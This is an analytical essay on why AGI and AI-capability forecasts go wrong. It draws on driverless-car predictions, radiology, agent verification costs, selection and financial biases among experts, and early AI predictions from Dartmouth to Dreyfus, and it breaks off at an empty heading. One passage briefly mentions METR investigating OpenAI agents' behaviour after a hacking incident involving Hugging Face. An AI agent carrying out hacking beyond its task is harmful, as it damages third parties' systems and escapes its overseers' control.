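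*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents' success falls faster on long tasks than it would if steps failed independently. The paper attributes this to errors that occur together, but if the average error rate stays the same, clustering should raise the success rate. An agent that gets 99% of steps right could complete almost 99% of its 100-step tasks if all its errors fell in the same few tasks. A more likely cause is that errors become more frequent as a task goes on, perhaps because the agent builds on an earlier mistake.

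### Driverless cars

Driverless cars worked in demonstrations long before the public could use them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rode in a Google car on public roads in April 2012, as Brooks recalls in *My Early Experience with Self Driving Cars*. Several engineers and executives soon named dates for wider use:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Templeton, who had advised Google's car project | 2013 | Robotaxis in London on June 22, 2026 | Close: three companies were awaiting approval shortly before that date |
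| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | 2015 | Driverless cars so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence | Wrong |
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Wrong |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | Wrong |
| Chris Urmson, by then head of Aurora | 2019 | A few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years | About right |

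Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* collected the forecasts by Wang and Zimmer. It also reports that in 2019 Elon Musk called it "financially insane" to buy any car but a Tesla, since Teslas would be fully self-driving. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes a scorecard in which Brooks tracks forecasts that car company executives have made since 2017. The executives expected self-driving cars to be generally available within a few years, but none of their forecasts had come true by 2024. *Hindsight 2021* (2021) notes that Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020.

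Google's project became Waymo, which now carries passengers without a driver in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The service provided 500,000 trips a week in May, with a target of a million by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). In November, Fortune reported more than half a million.

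Freeways took Waymo longest. It had wanted to use them since the project began in 2009, but it didn't offer driverless freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). A car usually only has to stay in its lane and keep its distance, but rare situations such as roadworks and police operations are difficult, and higher speeds make any crash more severe.

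A large fleet of cars often encounters rare situations. In May 2026 Waymo said that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). At that rate, one failure per 100,000 passes would cause an incident about every ten days. Waymo paused its freeway service that month, and in June it reported more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed work zones on freeways.

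The cars returned to freeways in July, and the problem recurred. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company then paused freeway rides in every city (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

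Waymo says that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers do, and nobody was hurt in the construction zone on November 5. The ban shows that a good average isn't enough for California's regulator, which wants proof that the cars can reliably handle particular hazards, including construction zones, where people work close to traffic. The regulator also has reason to treat a software fault differently from one driver's mistake, because cars with the same software can make the same error, as the three in the construction zone did.

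Companies handle some rare situations by having remote operators watch the cars and intervene. This lets a service start before the software can deal with everything, but it adds to the cost of each ride and doesn't prevent every failure. In the incident that drew attention to Waymo's freeway problems in May, a passenger's video showed a remote operator taking over before the car sped through a work zone.

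Brooks blames part of the delay in self-driving cars on the decision to put all the technology in the car. He thinks they could have arrived much sooner if governments had also adapted the roads.

The forecasters were mostly right that cars would be able to drive themselves, though they were several years too early. Their largest error was about how widely people would use the cars. Zimmer expected autonomous cars to provide most Lyft rides across the United States by 2021, but five years after that deadline Waymo still serves only 15 areas. Urmson's 2019 forecast of a small number of vehicles was much better, and he told Slate that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere. He had led Google's project, so his mistake in 2015 can't have come from knowing too little about the technology.

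Templeton says in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026) that he based his impressively accurate robocar date on his real forecasts but gave the exact day as a joke. Also, when many people predict dates, a few will come close by luck.

### Radiologists and the task of reading scans

AI can become good at a task without replacing the people who do it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

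In 2017 researchers at Stanford University presented CheXNet, a program that detected pneumonia in 420 chest X-rays more accurately than four radiologists did on average. A year later, John Zech and colleagues found that similar programs often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Later systems proved useful in ordinary clinics. In MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read.

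Yet demand for radiologists grew. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. These figures are too old to reflect any effect of the 2026 models. Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images.

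Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scans a patient needs. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. If AI took over all the reading, hospitals could do the same work with 64% as many radiologists. But if faster readings led doctors to order 56% more scans, and the radiologists' other work grew by the same percentage, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

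Hinton was therefore partly right about the task but wrong about what it meant for the occupation. Following his advice could have caused a lasting shortage of radiologists, because each one trains for many years.

### Whether software will spread faster

Cars and hospitals may be poor guides to AI that works on a computer. A bad report doesn't injure anyone, a company can start using a new model within a day, and no regulator has to approve it city by city. AI agents have spread much faster than driverless cars. AI companies' revenue and agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so quickly that a delay of a decade or more, as with cars, now seems unlikely for much office work.

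People can also check an agent's work before they use it, whereas a passenger can't try a journey ten times and keep the best one. If a computer can recognise a correct answer, a model that succeeds 37% of the time will almost certainly produce one within ten attempts. Repeated attempts, which make a demonstration misleading, make the result dependable when each attempt can be checked. This probably helped AI to succeed early in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a mistake.

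When a person must check a model's output, the time that takes matters as much as the model's success rate. Suppose a report takes five hours to write by hand, AI gets it right half the time, and someone rewrites the failures by hand. If checking takes half an hour, the average report takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 hours. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to 5.5 hours, which is longer than writing the report without AI.

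Evidence from companies in 2026 suggests that agents still need this checking. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, even though Naam estimates that the agents reach 80% success only on very short research tasks. This works because the researchers can test much of the agents' work and discard what fails. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to let agents work alone, though this is a commentator's judgement.

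Some mistakes on a computer are also hard or impossible to undo. In 2026 OpenAI invited METR to investigate its agents' behaviour after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's tests measure little of this kind of risk. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, and METR acknowledges this. An agent that pays invoices or changes a live database can't make ten attempts and keep the best, so the company using it would need to know something close to its 99% horizon.

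## How selection, money and colleagues shape expert opinion

Experts' opinions depend on who becomes an expert, who pays for the work and whom they talk to, as well as on individual mistakes such as misreading a benchmark or trusting a demonstration too much. Selection, money and colleagues could make a whole field expect AGI too early, even if each member reasoned carefully.

### Who enters the field

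People who expect AI to succeed are probably more likely to work on it. Suppose 300 students know the same facts about AI, and 100 of them expect AGI in 20 years, 100 in 40 and 100 in 80. If 30 students from the first group, 15 from the second and 5 from the third become AI researchers, the median student expects AGI in 40 years but the median researcher expects it in 20. This difference existed before the researchers began their training, and it doesn't require any of them to have reasoned badly.

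This argument comes from *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, the research group behind the large surveys of AI researchers. The group looked for the bias in public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) found that, in predictions made since 2000, the median date from people working on AGI was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers.

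The researcher Stuart Armstrong added these figures to a post by AI Impacts:

| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10–25 years | Predicted it in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, but they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

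The groups in the table are tiny, and we can't tell from the gap between them what caused it. AGI researchers might have seen progress that others hadn't noticed. They might also have underestimated how long their own projects would take, as people generally do. Grace concluded that all the explanations would produce roughly the same pattern of dates.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, from June 2015, estimated that surveying groups selected for optimism makes forecasts around two decades too early. AI Impacts reasoned that the bias was probably no larger than the gap between those groups' forecasts and other groups' forecasts. The estimate predates modern language models, and applying it to later surveys would have been risky. It would have moved the 2016 survey's date two decades later, but by December 2024 the researchers themselves had moved it about two decades earlier.

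LEAP's data give less support to the idea that AI careers attract people who already expect AGI much sooner than others do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median AGI date among the panel's superforecasters, who mostly became known for forecasting geopolitics, was three years earlier than the median among its experts. If selection had a large effect, the experts should expect AGI well before the superforecasters do.

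The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts in its first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Selection could still matter, because everyone on the panel had agreed to forecast AI regularly, and economists who find the subject silly probably declined. With around 70 to 120 people in each group, a small difference could also easily go unnoticed.

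Company leaders differ from the panel far more than the panel's groups differ from one another. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Selection could explain part of this gap, since founding an AI company probably takes more confidence than joining one. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the panel can't show whether the leaders' staff agree with them.

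A proper test would be to ask students, before they choose a field, when they expect AGI, and then follow their careers. If those who became AI researchers had given the same dates as equally informed classmates, selection could not explain a later gap between the two groups. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Which forecasts get published

Even if experts' predictions were unbiased as a group, the published ones could still be too early. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests several reasons. People like to state opinions they think others don't share, which favours very late dates as well as very early ones. But someone who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer more worrying books.

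Collecting predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

The same thing can happen even when the collector makes no mistake. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AGI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others may have no reason to. A reader who collects dates from the books will find only the early ones.

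If publication has this effect, public statements should give earlier dates than surveys, which people answer whether or not they have anything bold to say. In 2015 they did, by less than a decade according to AI Impacts' very rough estimate. Company leaders today also give earlier dates than the LEAP panel, but they are different people from the panelists. The leaders' own anonymous answers would be a better comparison.

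### How promises attract money

Developers who promise a great deal may get the money to deliver it, a process the sociologist Harro van Lente described in 1993. They make a broad promise, such as AGI, and investors and governments fund it and turn it into specific requirements, such as a cheaper model by next year. Developers who meet the requirements can promise more, while those who miss them have to explain the delay or revise the promise.

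In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), Borup, Brown and colleagues examine how a promise attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. A forecast can therefore be too early given the evidence at the time, but become less wrong because people invested in making it happen. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which studies AI companies' essays about AGI, draws on this work.

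Promising too much can also harm a field. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied several medical technologies, including attempts to transplant animal organs into people. They argue that such fields depend on promises because they need money long before they have a product. But in some cases, failed promises severely damaged the reputation of whole professions and industries.

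Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. Many said they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to secure funding, though they also worried that hype would make people expect more than they could deliver. They were talking about promises in general, not predictions of when AGI would arrive. Galanos also blames influential people with no technical expertise in AI for much of the utopian and apocalyptic talk about it.

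Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that investors who want quick returns encourage researchers to exaggerate how fast and original their work is. The language of research papers has become more sensational. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted sensational terms in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, while the rate in other sciences rose much more slowly.

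That is about one extra term in a 200-word abstract. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that AI writing assistants caused some of the recent increase. An abstract can also use excited language without predicting that AGI will come soon, so the increase is weak evidence about AGI forecasts.

Company shares increase the money at stake, because their price depends on what investors expect. Suppose a company will be worth $1,000 billion if it builds AGI by 2030 and $200 billion if it doesn't.

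At a 10% chance of AGI: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 200 = $280 billion

At a 20% chance of AGI: 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 200 = $360 billion

A chief executive who persuades investors that the chance is 20% instead of 10% raises the company's value by 29%, even if the company has built nothing new. Employees who own shares benefit too.

People with a financial interest in a forecast may still sincerely believe it. Someone who already expected AGI soon had a good reason to found an AI company, or to accept shares in one as pay, so the belief may have come first. Some early forecasts, such as Amodei's warning about unemployment, also look like poor advertising. A cynic could answer that a product able to put millions out of work sounds powerful, and Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, observes that pessimistic stories about AI have done very well in the media. But people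 can use such arguments to find a selfish motive for almost any forecast.

### Optimism at Google

Evidence from Google suggests that people can be too optimistic about their employer even when they gain nothing from it. From 2005 to 2007, the company ran markets in which employees bet play money on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. They could exchange their winnings for raffle tickets, which gave them a reason to bet accurately.

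Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google employees' bets were still too optimistic. On questions with two possible answers, market prices implied a 46% chance of the outcome that was better for Google, but it happened only about 20% of the time. New employees and programmers tended to bet more optimistically than their colleagues. The bias was about 4.4 percentage points larger the day after Google's shares rose by 2%, though this effect faded after a day.

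Google employees were too optimistic only about things they could control, such as finishing projects and opening offices, and not about demand for the company's products. The bias shrank as they gained experience with the prediction markets. Good financial news seems to have made them sincerely more hopeful for a short time. These forecasts covered only the next few months at one company, and nobody appears to have run a similar test on AGI dates.

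If money strongly affects when people expect AGI, their forecasts should become earlier as their financial stake grows, and should be earlier in front of investors than in private. Industry staff should also forecast earlier dates than academics, but LEAP found little sign of this difference. That is the best evidence so far against a large effect on ordinary employees.

### What insiders know

Company leaders can reply that they forecast early dates because they see models months before anyone else. Some evidence supports them. Demis Hassabis was nearly right about when AI would solve a Millennium problem, while LEAP's experts were far too cautious. Outsiders learned only from METR's assessment how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

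However, seeing a model before its release mostly helps with forecasts about the next year, and much less with judging whether a method nobody has invented yet will work in 2030. Until the company releases the model, outsiders also can't tell whether a leader has seen something remarkable or is merely hopeful.

Insiders also risk their careers on their forecasts. A professor who leaves a permanent job for an AI company could lose a lot if progress stops, and a leader who keeps missing deadlines may lose the trust of investors and recruits. But insiders are paid now, and their errors may not become obvious for years. Elon Musk, for example, has kept announcing new dates despite the risk.

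### Why ten forecasts can count as one

When ten people forecast independently, some of their errors cancel in the average. If nine of them copied the tenth, nothing cancels. Suppose n forecasters typically miss by σ years, and their errors have a correlation of ρ with one another. Then

typical error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

The table assumes ten forecasters who each typically miss by ten years.

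| How they forecast | Correlation | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0 | 3.2 years | 10 |
| With some shared sources | 0.5 | 7.4 years | 1.8 |
| By copying one person | 1 | 10 years | 1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The forecasters' agreement may look like strong evidence when it mainly reflects their shared sources. Averaging also can't remove an error they all share, including one caused by selection.

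Copying other people's opinions can be sensible for each person and still mislead the group. Suppose everyone has a private clue about whether AGI will come early or late, and each clue is right two-thirds of the time. They announce their opinions in turn. If the first two people say "early", the third should say "early" too, even if their own clue points to "late", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same. A hundred people may then agree because of just two clues, which are both wrong one time in nine. Economists call this an information cascade and have produced it in laboratory experiments.

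### Whose forecasts people copy

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people concerned about AI risk were asking one another for AGI dates and treating each answer as new evidence, although most of the answers might go back to the same ten or so people.

In October 2022, Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people discuss AI risk, whose AGI forecasts they relied on most. Ninety-one people replied (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

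Some of these sources were not independent of one another either. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their forecasts depended on similar assumptions or arguments. But many respondents said they relied on their own judgement, and Clarke had expected fewer sources overall. The survey was open to anyone who saw it, so it can't show how common copying was, even on the two forums.

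People may also copy others' opinions without knowing it. One respondent later admitted that they had perhaps claimed an independent opinion when they had mostly picked up the beliefs of people around them. A commenter on Clarke's first post pointed out that someone who hears "AGI is N years away" along with technical reasons may think the reasons convinced them when the speaker's reputation did. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to limit the problem by usually giving probabilities close to what they would be without other people's opinions, but finds it hard to separate the two kinds of estimate.

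A forecast can still be right when everyone repeating it got it from the same source. Another commenter remembered asking people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach a certain milestone soon. They had heard the forecast from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from Hassabis. The dozen or so people who repeated it had added almost nothing to it, but AI reached the milestone about a year later.

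The study of Google's markets provides stronger evidence that colleagues influence one another. Employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar bets, while people on different floors agreed no more than people in different cities. Google's American staff moved desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could test whether Google had simply seated like-minded people together. People's bets resembled those of their current and recent neighbours, but not those of the people they would sit near three months later, which suggests that sitting together made their bets similar.

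Most of these employees worked in Mountain View, in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several leading AI companies and AI safety groups are also based. People there could pick up AGI dates from each other in shared offices and at parties, but no published study seems to have compared AGI dates in the Bay Area with those of similar people elsewhere. If dates spread this way, they should cluster by workplace or social circle and move when one influential person changes their mind. Sarma and colleagues report wide disagreement within the same organisations, which is evidence against a strong version of this idea.

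### Sceptics' careers and audiences

Sceptics also have careers, audiences and earlier statements to defend. A critic who has argued for years that language models can't reason may lose readers by saying that the models can. "AGI will never happen" also attracts more attention than "AGI might take 25 years".

Academic studies of hype sometimes assume what they need to show. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats AGI as a fiction that fear, greed and investment keep alive, partly on the ground that it is "not technically feasible". Every forecast of AGI would be hype if that were true, but describing how investors and companies behave can't establish whether AGI is technically feasible.

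People who warn against exaggeration can still err in the opposite direction. Thais wrote in 2024 that companies had tested only a handful of prototype driverless cars on public roads, and that safe and reliable ones were not coming soon. By the last quarter of that year, driverless cars were already providing 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. Thais also described language models as perhaps "of limited practical utility".

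People can reject forecasts, as well as copy them, for social reasons. Geoffrey Miller commented on Clarke's first post that AI safety researchers might dismiss critics such as Gary Marcus partly because their own circle does, and might even take Marcus's pessimism as a sign that AGI is near. Sceptics could just as easily dismiss anything an AI company employee says. Knowing the speaker's motives doesn't show whether the forecast is right in either case.

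### Why researchers still underestimated benchmarks

Selection may make researchers more optimistic than other people without making them too optimistic, which could explain why they still expected too little progress on so many benchmarks. LEAP's public panel expected less progress than its experts in 71% of comparisons. For example, 23% of the experts but only 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI had nearly done so by September 2026, so the experts underestimated progress less than the public did.

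Most researchers also have little financial reason to exaggerate a benchmark forecast. A chief executive may raise billions by promising AGI, but a professor gains nothing by predicting in a survey that a score will reach 80% rather than 50%. Google's employees were too optimistic about their own projects, but most people who forecast a benchmark aren't building the model that will set the next record.

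Colleagues can spread caution as well as enthusiasm. In 2022, apart from their own forecasts, Clarke's respondents relied most on those of Cotra, who expected transformative AI around 2040. Fewer named Kokotajlo, who expected AGI much sooner. Cotra has since found her forecasts for AI in software much too conservative, so those who relied on her may have underestimated progress too.

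## Optimism among AI researchers before language models

Several founders of AI promised human-level AI within about twenty years, and they were wrong by decades. Many of their colleagues expected a much longer wait, and hardly any expert published a date from the early 1970s to the early 1990s. People who doubt current AGI dates therefore overstate the record when they say, as they often do, that AI experts have been promising human-level AI within about twenty years since the 1950s.

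### The famous predictions

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a plan for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months of 1956 studying how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time.

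*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the proposal's predictions "very wrong", because every task on the list turned out to be much harder than the organisers thought. But the proposal gave no date for human-level AI, and progress on one problem in a summer is a modest aim. The organisers' private hopes were probably higher. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes John McCarthy, who said half a century after the workshop that it had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought".

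Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was bolder. On November 14, 1957 he gave a talk in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell, and the two published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon told his audience that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", without giving a year. He did give a deadline of ten years for four narrower predictions:

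| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer "will be the world's chess champion" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Not by 1967, though AI had done it many times by 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | Hard to judge, since Simon didn't specify which critics or how many |
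| "Most theories in psychology" will be computer programs, or statements about them | Not by 1967 |

Chess took about 40 years instead of the ten Simon had forecast, and it required vastly more powerful computers than he had, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Chessprogramming's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, because they "knew too much about chess". That person's knowledge of chess was evidently a better guide here than Simon's knowledge of computers.

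Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, part of a website about failed AGI forecasts, lists it under 1965, with a deadline of 1985. Simon did repeat the forecast in a 1965 book, but he first wrote it in a 1960 essay, so the original deadline was 1980.

The essay is more moderate than this sentence suggests, because Simon expected people to keep many jobs through comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at. Suppose a machine can process 50 invoices or make two repairs in an hour, while a person can process five invoices or make one repair. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 25 invoices for every repair, while the person gives up only five. The company gets more done if the person makes the repairs. Simon therefore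 expected that in 1985 people would be operating earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and solving some kinds of unusual problems.

Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. But Simon clearly distinguished what machines would be able to do from what they would be economical to use for, and he was cautious only about the second. The economist Richard Langlois found in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) that the essay's predictions about work had held up remarkably well. Simon was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980 but much closer about which jobs people would keep.

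The most extreme prediction may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, as saying that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, made serious mistakes elsewhere in the article. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months at a time.

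In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off an intelligence explosion would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the wait he predicted had grown from 16 years to about 24.

### Why chess and theorem proving seemed central

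In their 1957 talk, Simon and Newell distinguished two kinds of problem. Computers could already solve well-structured problems, where the goal is a number and somebody knows a workable procedure for reaching it. Most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured. For example, no formula measures the quality of a sick-leave policy.

Chess seemed to connect the two. It has exact rules, but a player can't examine every possibility. With about 30 possible moves in each position, looking ahead three moves for each side means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. People manage by considering only the few moves that look promising. Simon and Newell thought that they could program such rules of thumb, called heuristics, and that people also use heuristics for ill-structured problems. A program with good heuristics would then have the beginnings of judgement and intuition.

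They had some evidence. Their program Logic Theorist used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Other programs played draughts fairly well, designed small electric motors and composed music. Simon admitted in the talk that successful examples were "still very few".

Many of the field's pioneers shared this view of chess. A 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes describes their faith that understanding great chess playing would mean reaching "the core of human intellectual behavior". It adds that someone should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play chess badly.

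The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, without heuristics. This should have worried optimistic researchers, because it showed that a task that seemed to need insight could be done by a method that would be no help with a sick-leave policy.

Armstrong and colleagues still consider the Dartmouth organisers' confidence reasonable for 1955. The organisers had often solved hard problems by building a simple model and improving it, and computers were already doing calculations that only very able people could do before. Nobody yet knew that understanding an English sentence would be much harder for a machine than advanced arithmetic. One warning sign, however, was how little memory computers had. The IBM 701, designed by Nathaniel Rochester, another organiser, had about nine kilobytes. Anyone who believed that such a computer could be intelligent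 had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. The organisers accepted that computers might be too small, but thought the main obstacle was writing the programs.

### Dreyfus and the first step

The best-known early critic was Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing. His paper for the research organisation RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), pointed to a repeated pattern of early success, large promises and unexpected difficulty. In translation, researchers quickly built a mechanical dictionary, and many felt that a working system was close. After ten years and about $16 million of American government funding, they still didn't have one. In 1960 the creator of a geometry program wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Simon and Newell's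 chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960.

Dreyfus thought that researchers kept making these promises because they pictured intelligence as a continuum, with current programs at the low end and people further along. If that were so, any success would be progress towards human intelligence. He divided intelligent activity into four areas instead:

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's expectation for digital computers |
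|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Success |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, logic | Success |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go | Only a little progress |
| Informal activity | Riddles, natural language, recognising varied patterns | Failure |

Success at draughts was no reason to expect success at conversation, because the rules of draughts settle which facts matter, while almost any fact might matter in conversation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this inference the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. He also compared them to a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. In 2021, Melanie Mitchell made much the same objection to AI forecasts.

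The argument shows that a first step doesn't guarantee a second, but it gives no way to tell which first steps will lead to further progress. Dreyfus went further and claimed that "the boundary is near" and that informal thinking would need a machine entirely different from a digital computer. Seymour Papert of MIT answered in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. Papert turned out to be right about that. Digital computers now beat every human at chess, and they run language models that handle ambiguity Dreyfus thought computers couldn't handle.

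Dreyfus was more accurate about the methods of his time. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, who had suggested a machine that works with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose parts have no simple individual functions. That is a fair description of a neural network, the kind of program behind language models. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate such a machine, given enough memory and time.

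An AI researcher in 1965 would have had good reasons to ignore Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who contradicted nearly every specialist he quoted, in an insulting tone. Armstrong and colleagues find it troubling that, by every sensible test, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference should have been more reliable forecasters than Dreyfus.

### What other researchers expected

Others besides Dreyfus had doubts, including some insiders. In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, debated McCarthy and Minsky in 1961. When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

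A poll from 1972 gives the best picture of opinion in the field as a whole. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported when 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, expected computers with adult human intelligence:

| Expected wait | Share | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20–50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

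The first group was wrong. By most definitions of AGI, the second group was wrong too, though perhaps not by much. If AGI arrives in 2030, a 50-year forecast will have been eight years too early. The third group's forecasts have not been too early so far.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's poll, 50 years, was longer than the median in almost all later surveys, which was mostly 30 to 40 years. The poll seems to have offered only five answer choices, so some people who expected 35 years may have rounded up. It had 63 usable answers, while the best-known collection of predictions contains only 11 other predictions from before 1980, so if the poll and the famous predictions disagree, the famous ones are more likely to be the exceptions.

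According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie wrote very little about how the poll was done, and it isn't clear that he ran it himself. The poll also came 15 years after Simon's talk, when several early promises had failed, so researchers may have been more hopeful in 1960.

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and tracked down many of the original forecasts. He places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973, and thinks people commonly exaggerate how optimistic researchers were even then. Afterwards, few experts treated human-level AI as a realistic prospect for the next few decades, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The collection of predictions he used has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate for the brain. He found no surveys of experts between 1972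 and 2005, a gap that covers much of the period in which they are said to have always predicted AI in twenty years.

### Expert systems

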